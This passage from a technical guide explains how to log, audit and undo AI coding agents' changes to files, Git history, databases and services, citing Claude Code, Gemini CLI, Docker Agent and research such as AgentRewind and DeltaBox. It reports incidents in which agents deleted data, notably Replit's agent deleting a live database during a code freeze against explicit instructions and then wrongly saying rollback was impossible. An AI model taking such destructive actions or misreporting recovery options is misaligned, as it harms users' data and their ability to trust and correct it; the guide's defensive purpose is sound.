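| 10:05, ran 40 tests | 519 × 7 + 1005 + 40 = 4678 | 678 |

Someone now changes 480 to 12 to hide the size of the deletion. The middle entry's hash should then be 051, but the log still has 519. If they correct that hash, the last one should be 402, but the log still has 678. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end.

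Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves a consistent chain. The chain is only useful if someone keeps a copy of a recent hash elsewhere. An auditor who saved the hash 678 would notice that the log now ends in 402. The auditor can also use the saved hash to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

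Even an intact chain doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete when the program wrote them. If the harness failed to record a command, or recorded the wrong user, the chain preserves that mistake. The chain also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the log.

Git protects its commits, but not its reflog, in a similar way. It computes each commit's ID from the commit's contents and the ID of the commit before it. If an agent rewrites an old commit, the IDs of all later commits change, and colleagues with a copy of the original will notice when they next compare branches.

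### Secrets, retention and volume

A detailed record can also leak secrets. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores transcripts, including any secrets in them, as plain text protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If an administrator turns on command details, telemetry can contain secrets too, because Claude Code sends the full command, which may include a password. Telemetry events can also include the developer's email address and, if switched on, the text of prompts. Companies should tell developers what they collect and limit who can read it.

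Redaction removes sensitive values from a record. It works best before storage, because stored records get copied and backed up. A collector, the program that receives events and passes them on, can search for known secret formats and replace any matches. This misses passwords that look like ordinary words, and an aggressive filter may remove a file path needed to explain an accident. In a hash chain, redaction has to come before hashing, because changing an old entry breaks the chain. Alternatively, the system can keep the text in a separate store and chain only its hash, so that deleting the text later leaves the chain intact.

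Logging defaults differ between products from the same company. Niemi, writing for Elastic, which sells log storage, reports that Claude Code omits prompts and command details from the logs it exports by default, whereas Cowork includes them once an administrator sets up the export.

A longer retention period helps with problems that people discover late, but it also leaves more for a thief to find. Thirty days is long enough for a deleted database, which somebody usually notices within hours, but it may be too short for a leaked key or a subtle bug. One option is to keep full transcripts for a few weeks and the events, without their sensitive details, for a year or more. Developers can change Claude Code's retention period with `cleanupPeriodDays` or turn transcripts off. Since version 2.1.248, though, Claude Code has generally kept transcripts from the desktop app until someone sets a limit.

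Deletion can fail too. After each cleanup, Claude Code can send an event with the number of old files it couldn't delete. It pauses the cleanup if it can't determine from the settings how long to keep files. No automatic cleanup removes the memory snapshots that a developer makes to investigate a crash, which contain the whole conversation and any credentials the program held.

Storage is seldom the main expense. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of Claude Code transcripts on one machine in October 2025. If 50 developers each produced 2,000 events a day at 5 KB per event, the company would collect 500 MB a day, or about 125 GB in a year of 250 working days. Storing that much data is cheap, but there is far too much for people to read. Claude Code only sends the events, so the company has to set up its own alerts, such as for a session that switches to the mode that bypasses permissions or a production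 credential that appears in a development session.

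## Undoing changes to files and code

A log entry can show that an agent deleted a file, but restoring the file requires a copy from before the deletion. Several programs on a developer's machine save such copies, each at different moments and for different files:

| Layer | When it saves | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor undo | As an open file changes | That one file | Deleted files, and usually anything from before the editor last closed |
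| Agent checkpoint | Before a prompt or an edit | Files the harness tracks, sometimes the conversation | Varies by product |
| Git commit | When someone commits | Tracked files | Uncommitted edits and ignored files |
| Git reflog | When a branch or `HEAD` moves | Commits that no branch leads to any more | Anything nobody committed |
| Filesystem snapshot | On a schedule or on command | Every file on that filesystem, including ignored files and `.git` | Later changes, and everything if the disk fails |
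| Copy on another machine | At each backup or push | Whatever the copy includes | Changes since the last copy |

It is usually best to start with the narrowest layer that covers the damage, because a broad restore also reverses good work.

### Claude Code's checkpoints

Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt. When one of its editing tools is about to change a file, the harness first saves the file's old contents. To go back, the developer types `/rewind` and picks an earlier prompt. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's documentation lists three ways to restore:

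- Restore code and conversation: both return to their state before that prompt.
- Restore code: the files go back, but the model still has the discarded attempt in its context.
- Restore conversation: the files stay as they are, and the old prompt reappears in the input field for the developer to edit or resend.

The same menu can summarise part of the conversation, which changes no files.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes these snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one. A developer can rewind a session after resuming it, but rewinding may restore nothing once the snapshots are gone.

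Programs can also run the agent through Anthropic's software development kit, where checkpointing is optional. According to the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a program can rewind files automatically if checkpointing is on, for example when a test fails. Rewinding restores modified files and deletes newly created ones, but leaves the conversation unchanged.

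### What a rewind leaves unchanged

Claude Code's rewind can't undo changes made by shell commands. Claude Code doesn't track these changes because the harness can't determine in advance which files a command will change.

A rewind can leave the project in an inconsistent state. For example, if the agent renames `session.ts` to `login-session.ts` with `mv` and then updates the import in `auth.ts` with its editing tool, a rewind restores the old import but not the old file name, so the program no longer builds.

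Anthropic documents three more gaps:

- Subagents: a rewind doesn't restore most subagents' edits. The exception is a skill, a set of reusable instructions, that runs as a subagent in the foreground during the user's own turn.
- Outside edits: Claude Code normally doesn't capture changes by the developer or by another session, unless they affect a file that this session has also edited.
- Linked files: a rewind skips symbolic links and hard links, which are additional names for the same file. This affects settings files that developers link into several projects and packages that the pnpm package manager has hard-linked. Claude Code shows how many files it skipped.

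Developers can easily overlook that `/rewind` may not undo subagents' edits, because subagents use the same editing tools as the main agent. A developer who delegates a large refactoring to several subagents should commit first, since `/rewind` will probably undo very little of their work.

### Products that snapshot the whole project

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, saves the whole project when the user approves a tool that modifies files, according to the August 2026 edition of Google's *Checkpointing*. It commits the project's files to a separate "shadow" Git repository in the home directory, which doesn't affect the project's own history. It also saves the conversation and the pending tool call. The `/restore` command brings back the files and the conversation, then proposes the same call again so the user can change or ignore it.

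The feature is off by default. Both tools that Google gives as examples are editing tools, so a developer should test whether a shell command also triggers a snapshot. If it doesn't, restoring the latest snapshot to undo a command would also undo any good work done between the two.

Docker Agent avoids this problem by taking snapshots at the start and end of each turn, according to the August 2026 edition of Docker's *Snapshots*. It compares the files themselves, so it detects changes made by either an editing tool or a script. The developer can undo the latest change or return to any earlier snapshot, including the state before the agent started, without changing the conversation.

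Docker Agent's snapshots leave out files that Git ignores and new files larger than 2 MiB, and they cover only the folder where the agent is working. They don't work outside a Git repository. Like Gemini CLI's checkpoints, they are off by default.

OPENDEV, a terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), uses both methods. It logs the edits made by its own tools and takes a shadow Git snapshot at every step that modifies files. The log alone would not include changes made by a command such as `npm install`, which can rewrite the project's list of exact package versions.

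Cursor's checkpoints are closer to Claude Code's. Cursor's July 2025 documentation says they are local, separate from Git, and cover the agent's changes but not manual edits. A reply in the 2026 forum thread *Cursor 3* says they work the same way in version 3, and that Cursor creates one for every prompt that leads to code changes. Cloud and background sessions have no restore button, and a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is intentional.

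### One session with five changes

Suppose the login agent is working on the web shop in its own worktree, and everything is committed when the session begins. After a single prompt, the agent does five things:

1. It edits `auth.ts` with its editing tool.
2. It deletes `seed.ts` with `rm`.
3. It creates `notes.md` with its editing tool and doesn't add it to Git.
4. It commits the first two changes with `git commit -am`, which leaves out new files.
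5. It pushes the branch to the server.

The developer wants to undo all of it:

| Method | Edited file | Deleted file | New file | Commit | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor undo | Only if the file is open | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code rewind | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Docker Agent snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `git revert` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a new commit | Only after another push |
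| Filesystem snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full backup on another machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two rows assume that the copy was made just before the session and includes the main repository's `.git` folder, which stores the worktree's commits.

No single method covers everything, but two commands from Git and one deletion are enough:

```sh
git revert --no-edit 9d3e7c1    # restore both files in a new commit
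rm notes.md                     # remove the file that Git doesn't track
git push origin agent/login     # send the new commit to the server
```

If the developer also wants to use `/rewind`, it is simpler to run the revert first. A rewind changes `auth.ts` but not the branch, so the restored file becomes a new uncommitted edit, which blocks the revert.

Reverting the agent's commit undoes its changes but leaves the commit in the branch's history. Colleagues may already have downloaded that commit, and an automated system may have deployed it.

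### Recovering commits with Git

If the agent hasn't pushed the commit, the developer can remove it from the branch instead. `git reset --soft HEAD~1` moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone. With `--hard`, Git also resets the tracked files, which discards any uncommitted edits to them.

Even a soft reset isn't always an exact undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested it on small repositories. When the agent's commit had completed a pending merge, the reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Git would then record the developer's next commit as an ordinary commit instead of a merge, and could later try to merge the same changes again.

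The reflog can undo a mistaken reset, because it still lists the commit the branch pointed to before. The developer can attach a new branch to that commit:

```sh
git reflog agent/login                    # find the earlier commit
git branch rescued-login agent/login@{1}  # give it a branch again
```

Commits are harder to recover after a cleanup because Git deletes a branch's reflog along with the branch, and a worktree's own `HEAD` reflog along with the worktree. If an agent worked without a branch, as in the Codex app, deleting its worktree may leave commits that no branch or reflog lists. `git fsck --lost-found` can still find them until Git clears out unused data.

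An agent can also delete that data itself. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test task in which teammates' work survives only as commits from deleted branches. The agent has to recover these commits and purge leaked passwords from the repository. If it purges the passwords first, it permanently destroys the teammates' work.

### Why uncommitted work is the weak point

Git can't recover edits that were never staged or committed. Suppose `auth.ts` contained an hour of the developer's unstaged edits when the agent changed it. `git restore auth.ts` would remove both the developer's edits and the agent's. A Claude Code rewind would bring back the developer's edits, but only if the agent had changed the file with its editing tool.

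The developer should therefore commit before starting the agent, and the agent should commit after every working step:

```sh
git add -A
git commit -m "Checkpoint: login form validates input"
```

Each commit takes little space and saves all tracked and new files, whichever program changed them. Such commits would have preserved the unfinished work at Mergify. Untidy or broken commits on the agent's own branch don't matter, because the developer can squash them into one before merging.

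Frequent commits with `git add -A` risk including files that nobody has reviewed, such as a script into which the agent has copied a password. The commits should stay on the machine until the developer or an automated scanner has checked them. Git leaves ignored files such as `.env` out of these commits, so they need a copy elsewhere, preferably in a secrets manager.

### Undoing an agent's edit without losing later work

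A restore can itself destroy work if someone has edited the file since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of handling this:

- Restoring the whole file brought back the original text exactly but erased the later edits.
- A conditional restore goes ahead only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A three-way merge kept the later edits when they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve.

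To undo an agent's edit, a three-way merge compares the file as it was before the edit, as it was just after, and as it is now. It then removes only what the agent changed. `git revert` works this way too, so it is safer than restoring whole files when several people or agents share a branch.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of small text files, situations and methods, and nobody edited a file during a restore. It shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Gemini CLI's `/restore` has the same weakness, because it returns every project file to the snapshot, including files the developer has since edited by hand.

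### Filesystem snapshots and backups

Some filesystems, such as Btrfs and ZFS on Linux and APFS on the Mac, can save a snapshot of a whole volume's state almost instantly. The filesystem leaves the old data in place and writes changes elsewhere, so a new snapshot takes up almost no space. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of 10 to 100 milliseconds for taking a snapshot with Btrfs or a similar filesystem, and up to 10 seconds for copying a folder.

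A snapshot includes what Git leaves out, such as `.env`, installed packages and the `.git` folder itself. Rolling back the whole volume also undoes every other change made since the snapshot, including other agents' work, so copying only the damaged files out of the snapshot is usually better.

A snapshot and a Git repository are both on the same disk as the files they protect, so neither is a backup. If the disk fails or someone steals the laptop, the history is lost with the working files. A large enough deletion can also erase both, as in the reported junction accident. A second clone on the same disk protects against some deletions but not against a failed disk.

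Agent checkpoints can also be lost along with the files they back up. Gemini CLI and Docker Agent both keep their shadow repositories in the home directory by default, so a command with a stray `~/` could delete them and the project together.

Pushing to a server copies commits to another machine, but only those on the pushed branches. Stashed changes, ignored files and the reflog aren't copied. An agent that can push may also be able to force-push or delete branches, unless the server forbids it. A proper backup covers the whole project folder, keeps several older versions, and uses a login the agent doesn't have. Synchronising the folder with another computer isn't enough, because deletions may be copied too.

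### AgentRewind

Most of these methods restore files but not the agent's conversation, so the model may continue as if its discarded edits still existed. If the conversation is rolled back too, the model may repeat the same mistake.

AgentRewind, a research system from August 2026, saves the agent's context and a snapshot of the project folder at every model call. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong and what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores both the context and the files from that point and adds the note to the context. It takes earlier tool results from its log instead of running the commands again.

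Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks of their own, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. A run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
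| Start over with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a library and catalogue some image files, including six that were deliberately broken. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite the broken files with valid ones. The agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the originals exactly. The one that started over got them back each time but lost its finished repairs to the library, and it failed all 26 new attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and succeeded.

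The largest gains may not carry over to other work, because many of these tasks include operations that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also had no limit on tokens or time, so the higher success rates may have required more of either.

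A further test with GPT-5.4 removed one part of AgentRewind at a time. The success rate fell to 43.9% when the files were not restored, 51.2% without the note, and 65.9% when the context was not restored. The first two results are worse than not rewinding at all. The first suggests some caution with Claude Code's option to restore only the conversation, although a developer choosing when to use it may do better than an agent. After restoring both code and conversation, the developer can add to the old prompt a sentence about what failed.

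AgentRewind can't undo network requests, and it leaves `.env` files and secrets as they are. It also doesn't restore a `.git` folder at the top of the project, so the agent's commits remain after a rewind, as they do in Claude Code.

### Rollback-induced reflection

An agent's notes from a failed attempt can mislead it if they describe things that the rollback has undone. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with a method called rollback-induced reflection, which keeps general lessons, such as how a tool behaves, separate from claims about the current state. If the agent created a file and then rolled back, its memory may record that the approach once worked, but not that the file exists.

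The method also has a reviewer, the same model with different instructions, check progress at intervals and whenever the agent asks for a rollback, so the agent doesn't have to notice on its own that it is stuck. If the reviewer agrees to a rollback, another step looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, to preserve as much good work as possible.

The tests used simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and general questions that require tools (GAIA). The comparison methods included ReAct, which has no explicit recovery step, Reflexion, which learns from written feedback, and GA-Rollback, which restores earlier states. These are the average success rates across the three benchmarks:

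| Model | Rollback-induced reflection | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 47.00% | 43.91% (Reflexion) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.43% | 62.86% (ReAct) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.54% | 73.50% (Reflexion) |

The method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it reached 50.66% and Reflexion reached 52.63%. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, it reached 76.75%, compared with 70.48% for reflection alone and 69.37% for rollback alone. This gain required an average of 0.92 rollbacks and 9.85 additional model calls per task. None of the three benchmarks consists of software projects, so these results are weaker evidence for coding agents than the AgentRewind results.

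### DeltaBox

Restoring files doesn't restore the state of running programs. A development server may still hold the discarded code in memory, or a Python session may still contain variables from the failed attempt. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues first posted in May 2026, saves and restores files and process memory together.

For files, DeltaBox extends OverlayFS. At each checkpoint it freezes the current writable layer and places an empty one on top, so rolling back only requires switching layers. It also copies only the changed 4-kilobyte blocks of a file. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and starts a new process from that copy.

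DeltaBox is designed for speed because some systems try many solutions to one problem and constantly return to earlier states. In tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it did while the agent was waiting for the model. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average. E2B, an existing sandbox that saves the whole virtual machine, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and about 425 to restore. Saving and restoring took up 39% to 51% of total running time with existing sandboxes, but only 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

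These figures measure speed, not whether the agent solves more tasks. A developer who rewinds twice a day won't notice the difference in speed. DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox, so a write to a remote database remains after a rollback. In its normal setup, the file layers cover only the task's repository.

Saving the whole machine may help most in projects with several running parts. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) let agents return to full snapshots of a sandbox after a failure. They found that the benefit depended mainly on progress outside the repository, such as databases and running services. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells such sandboxes, but this finding limits when the product is useful. If all of an agent's progress is in the project's files, frequent commits preserve most of it with almost no overhead.

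## Undoing changes to databases, infrastructure and outside services

Restoring a project folder doesn't bring back a deleted customer record or recall an email that has already arrived, because those changes happen on other machines, often under another company's control. Some can be reversed exactly, some can only be offset, and a few can't be remedied.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what undoing them takes. This table applies their four classes, published in April 2026, to ten tools that an agent for the web shop might have:

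| Class | What undoing takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Read a file, query the orders, list the servers, fetch a web page |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Edit a tracked file, create a branch, switch a feature on or off |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable | Email a customer, book a courier |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Delete a storage volume that has no backup |

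Zhai and colleagues call an action "idempotent" if it changes nothing outside the agent. The name is misleading because programmers normally use it for any action that has the same result however many times it runs, which includes deleting a file.

The classes describe only the world state, which covers files, databases and outside services. The agent state is the conversation and the model's conclusions so far. A harness can always return to an earlier agent state by cutting off the later part of the conversation, but if the agent sent an email during that part, this removes the agent's record of the email without unsending it.

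An action's class also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a volume is irreversible only if nobody has a copy. Railway now lets users undo the deletion, but only within 48 hours. Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible, but a shop that can give refunds would probably call it compensable.

They argue that once an agent has taken a wrong action that is compensable or irreversible, a better model or planner cannot avoid the consequences. Only changing the tools helps, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving the irreversible step to the end. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful reminder to put effort into the tools.

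### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task, which is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. The web shop's agent has four idempotent tools and three reversible ones out of ten:

(4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7

The ratio is easy to calculate before a task begins, but it is a poor measure of risk. If the developer adds five more read-only tools, the ratio rises to 12/15, or 0.8, but the agent is no safer because it can still destroy the volume. Giving the volume a deletion delay instead also raises the ratio to 0.8 (8/10), and this does make the agent safer because the deletion can be reversed.

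The ratio counts tools without accounting for how often the agent uses them or how much harm each use can do. At PocketOS, for example, a single request did all the damage. Zhai and colleagues infer from the ratio that at least 30% of this agent's steps would have an unavoidable cost to undo. That inference holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, but coding agents mostly read and edit.

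Reading counts as harmless, although an agent that reads a password and passes it on causes a leak that nobody can undo. The ratio also fits coding agents poorly because their main tool is usually a shell, which can perform actions of all four classes. A harness would have to classify each command rather than each tool.

### Changing the instructions halfway through a task

Zhai and colleagues use the classes to decide how far an agent should go back when the user changes the instructions mid-task. Their program looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from that point on, and continues from there.

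They tested this on three simulated office tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. A language model rated the results from 1 to 5. These are the averages with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent:

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything possible and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
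| Continue with the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back only as far as necessary gave about the same quality as starting again and preserved far more work. But the test favoured this method, because the new instruction always arrived right after the first action that was hard to undo, so there was rarely more than one step to discard. The method also used about 137,000 tokens per run, compared with 117,000 for starting again.

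With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the new instruction (2.08) and worse than restarting (2.48). Choosing the right point to return to doesn't help much if the model can't make a sensible new plan from there.

### Undoing a committed database change

In the earlier example, the agent wrote a statement that closed 48,000 accounts instead of 12, and the developer rolled back the transaction. Suppose the agent had committed it at 10:04. A committed transaction can't be rolled back, so the developer would have to change the 47,988 wrongly closed accounts back to overdue.

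Changing every closed account back to overdue would be another mistake, because it would also reopen accounts that customers closed years ago. The developer needs to know which accounts the statement changed. The simplest way is to save the old values first, in the same transaction as the change:

```sql
-- before the change
CREATE TABLE accounts_undo AS
SELECT id, status FROM accounts
WHERE customer_id = 311
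  AND status = 'trial' OR status = 'overdue';

-- later, to reopen the wrong accounts
UPDATE accounts a
SET status = u.status
FROM accounts_undo u
WHERE a.id = u.id
  AND a.status = 'closed'
  AND a.customer_id <> 311;
```

The first statement deliberately uses the same faulty condition as the change, so it saves exactly the rows the change affects. The second statement checks for `closed`, so it skips any account whose status someone has since changed.

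If nobody saved the old values, point-in-time recovery may bring them back. Many databases write each change to a log. If the company has a full copy of the database and all the log files since then, it can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in between. In PostgreSQL, the main settings look like this:

```
restore_command = 'cp /backups/wal/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_time = '2026-09-21 10:03:59+00'
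```

PostgreSQL starts from the full copy, repeats the logged changes in order and stops just before the faulty commit. The developer should do this on a separate server. If somebody notices the mistake at 11:30, replacing the live database with the rebuilt one would erase almost an hour and a half of new orders. The developer should instead look up the wrongly closed accounts in the rebuilt database and correct only those accounts in the live one.

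Point-in-time recovery can't restore a database to a time before the oldest full copy or beyond a missing log file. It doesn't help if the logs were lost along with the database. It also can't unsend the notices that the shop may have automatically emailed to 47,988 customers about their closed accounts.

### Delayed deletion and deletion protection

Soft deletion marks data as deleted without removing it. A program might fill in a `deleted_at` column and hide the row, and a nightly job then removes rows that have been hidden for 30 days. Until then, clearing the column restores the row. Cloud providers do the same with whole volumes and databases, which is how Railway's 48-hour delay works.

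Soft-deleted rows have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice they are missing. Two days is enough for a database that customers use all day, but perhaps not for an archive that an accountant opens once a quarter. Soft deletion usually doesn't keep the old values when a row is changed, so if an agent overwrites every address in a table, there is nothing to restore. Soft deletion also fails if the agent can permanently delete the rows itself. The company may be legally required to permanently delete personal data, which limits how long it can keep those rows.

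Deletion protection is a setting that makes a provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the setting off. It undoes nothing, but it can make an undo unnecessary. Grigorev switched it on in two places after the DataTalks.Club deletion, and for the web shop's database the Terraform file would contain these lines among others:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  deletion_protection = true   # Amazon refuses to delete the database

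  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true     # Terraform refuses to plan its destruction
  }
}
```

Both settings protect the database as a whole but not its contents, so an agent with an ordinary database login can still delete every row. An agent that can edit the Terraform file and apply the changes can also remove both lines, so only a person should have the login that can switch off the protection.

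### Disposable branches and earlier versions

Some database services can create a branch of a database, a copy that shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so creating one takes little time or space even if the database is large. An agent can try a risky migration on a branch with realistic data, and the developer can delete the branch if the migration goes wrong.

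Unlike Git branches, database branches normally can't be merged to combine rows from both sides, so the developer runs the tested migration again on the live database. It can still fail there if the data has changed since the branch was created. A branch of the production database also contains real customers' addresses, so a test that sends reminders will send them to those customers.

The usual way to undo a change to the application itself is to redeploy an earlier version. If the company keeps each finished build, it can switch the servers back to yesterday's version within minutes, without first working out what the agent broke. Redeploying doesn't repair data that the faulty version wrote, and the old version may not even start if, for example, the agent's release renamed a database column that the old code still uses.

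Developers can split a database column rename across two releases. The first adds the new column and writes to both, and a much later one removes the old column. The previous version of the application still works until the old column is removed. An agent asked to rename a column will probably do it in one step unless told to split the change.

Applying an earlier Terraform configuration recreates a deleted database server, but the new server is empty and may have a different address.

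### Compensating actions in a customer order

A transaction normally covers one database. An order in the web shop also involves a payment company, a courier and an email provider, and they can't all commit or roll back together. Each step therefore needs its own compensating action:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the item | Release it | Another customer may have seen it as sold out |
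| Charge the card | Refund the charge | The payment company may keep its fee |
| Book the courier | Cancel the booking | There may be a cancellation fee |
| Email a confirmation | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

If the courier booking fails, the program refunds the charge and then releases the item, undoing the completed steps in reverse order. Database researchers described this pattern in 1987 and called it a saga. Zhai and colleagues cite it as the model for their classes.

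The program has to record each step outside the agent's conversation before starting that step. If the program crashes between the charge and the courier booking, the record shows that there may be a charge to refund. Compensating actions can fail too. For example, a refund may be impossible because the customer has closed the card, and a person then has to resolve the problem.

The order of the steps matters as much as the compensations. The email comes last here because it is the hardest step to undo, and by then every other step has succeeded.

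### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs apps. According to Fortune, the agent deleted the project's live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

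The freeze seems to have been an instruction with nothing to enforce it, like the rules at PocketOS. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway, though Fortune doesn't make clear whether he used Replit's rollback function or another route. Lemkin suspected, plausibly, that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that it was wrong.

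A developer who wrongly believes that a rollback won't work can make a temporary loss permanent, either by rebuilding the data in the same database and overwriting what was still recoverable, or by letting the provider's deletion delay run out. After a deletion, it is safer to stop the agent, leave the damaged system alone, and read the provider's documentation or contact its support team.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode that Replit was still building.

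When the development and production databases are separated, the agent works with the development database and has no login for the production one. Its changes reach production only through a release, which a person or an automated test can check first. This would have prevented the deletion at Replit. It doesn't stop a faulty migration that passes the check, because the release then repeats the mistake on the live data. Replit therefore also needed better rollback.

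### How much data a six-hour backup schedule can lose

Suppose the web shop has no point-in-time recovery, but copies its database to an independent location at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. The shop would lose one minute of data if an agent deleted the database at 12:01 p.m., and almost six hours if the deletion happened at 5:59 p.m. The worst loss is six hours, and the average is three if the deletion is equally likely at any time. At 200 orders an hour, that is up to 1,200 orders, or 600 on average.

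This assumes that each copy is ready immediately. If a copy takes an hour to create and transfer, the one started at noon isn't usable until 1 p.m. If data is deleted at 12:59 p.m., the latest usable copy is from 6 a.m., so the worst loss is about seven hours and the average loss is four hours.

The shop is also closed until the data is restored. If it takes 30 minutes to notice the deletion, an hour to find someone with access and two hours to load the backup, the outage lasts three and a half hours. More frequent backups reduce the lost data but don't shorten any of those steps.

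An agent's damage may also go unnoticed for a while. If it corrupts the order table at 11 a.m. on Monday and nobody notices until Wednesday, every backup from Monday noon onward contains the damage. A shop that keeps only its last four backups would have no clean one left. It needs to keep some older backups too, for example one a week for several months.

Agents cause accidents while they are working, so the most useful backup is often an extra one made just before a risky task. If the web shop backs up its database at 2 p.m. and the agent's migration goes wrong at 2:10, the shop loses only ten minutes of data, however often it normally makes backups.

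### Separate storage and separate deletion rights

A backup only helps if it survives the accident. At PocketOS, the backups the customer could see disappeared along with the volume, and at DataTalks.Club the automatic snapshots seemed to be deleted with the database. Keeping backups on a different disk isn't enough if the command or login that deletes the original data can delete them too.

The backup copies should therefore be in a separate account, preferably with another provider. As with logs, the storage service should lock each copy for a fixed period, and the backup program should have a login that can only add copies. The agent shouldn't have that login. A person with a different login removes expired copies, or the storage service deletes them on a fixed schedule.

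A replica is a second database that continuously copies the first. It keeps the service running if a server breaks, but it is not a backup, because it usually repeats a mistaken deletion within seconds. Synchronised folders are useful as backups only if the service keeps deleted files for a while. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago, after he asked it to update the page numbers in old lecture notes. He got the files back from Dropbox.

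### Rehearsing a restoration

A backup job can report success every night and still produce useless copies. It may save the wrong database, leave out a table that somebody added last year, or encrypt the copies with a key that exists only on the server they are meant to replace. The only reliable test is to restore one:

```sh
createdb restore_test
pg_restore --dbname=restore_test latest.dump
psql restore_test -c "SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders;"
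```

The query returns the number of orders and the time of the newest one. If the newest order is three months old, the developer finds the problem before a customer does. Grigorev now runs a test like this automatically every night.

An automated test doesn't show whether people can carry out a recovery themselves. A team should also occasionally restore the whole system on a new machine, without help from the person who set it up, and time the process. This shows whether others can find the passwords and whether the two-hour recovery time in the plan is realistic. The test machine should be unable to send emails or charge cards, because a restored online shop may immediately start processing old orders.

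### The report of a deleted television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared five weeks before the premiere. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Outlets around the world repeated the story, but they all relied on Aftonbladet, which cited unnamed sources.

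TV4's statements changed. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a spokesman first blamed a technical failure, and TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently. Later, TV4 said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

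Press accounts disagree on how firm the denial was. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that Lindqvist stopped short of ruling out AI, whereas Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which draws on Euronews, quotes her as saying that the claim is not true. The two explanations, AI and human error, could both be partly right, since giving an agent too much access is also a human error. But TV4 hasn't published its investigation, and nobody has named the agent or described its task, so AI's involvement is unconfirmed. Even so, Tom's Hardware later mentioned the deletion in its article on Baude without adding that TV4 disputes it.

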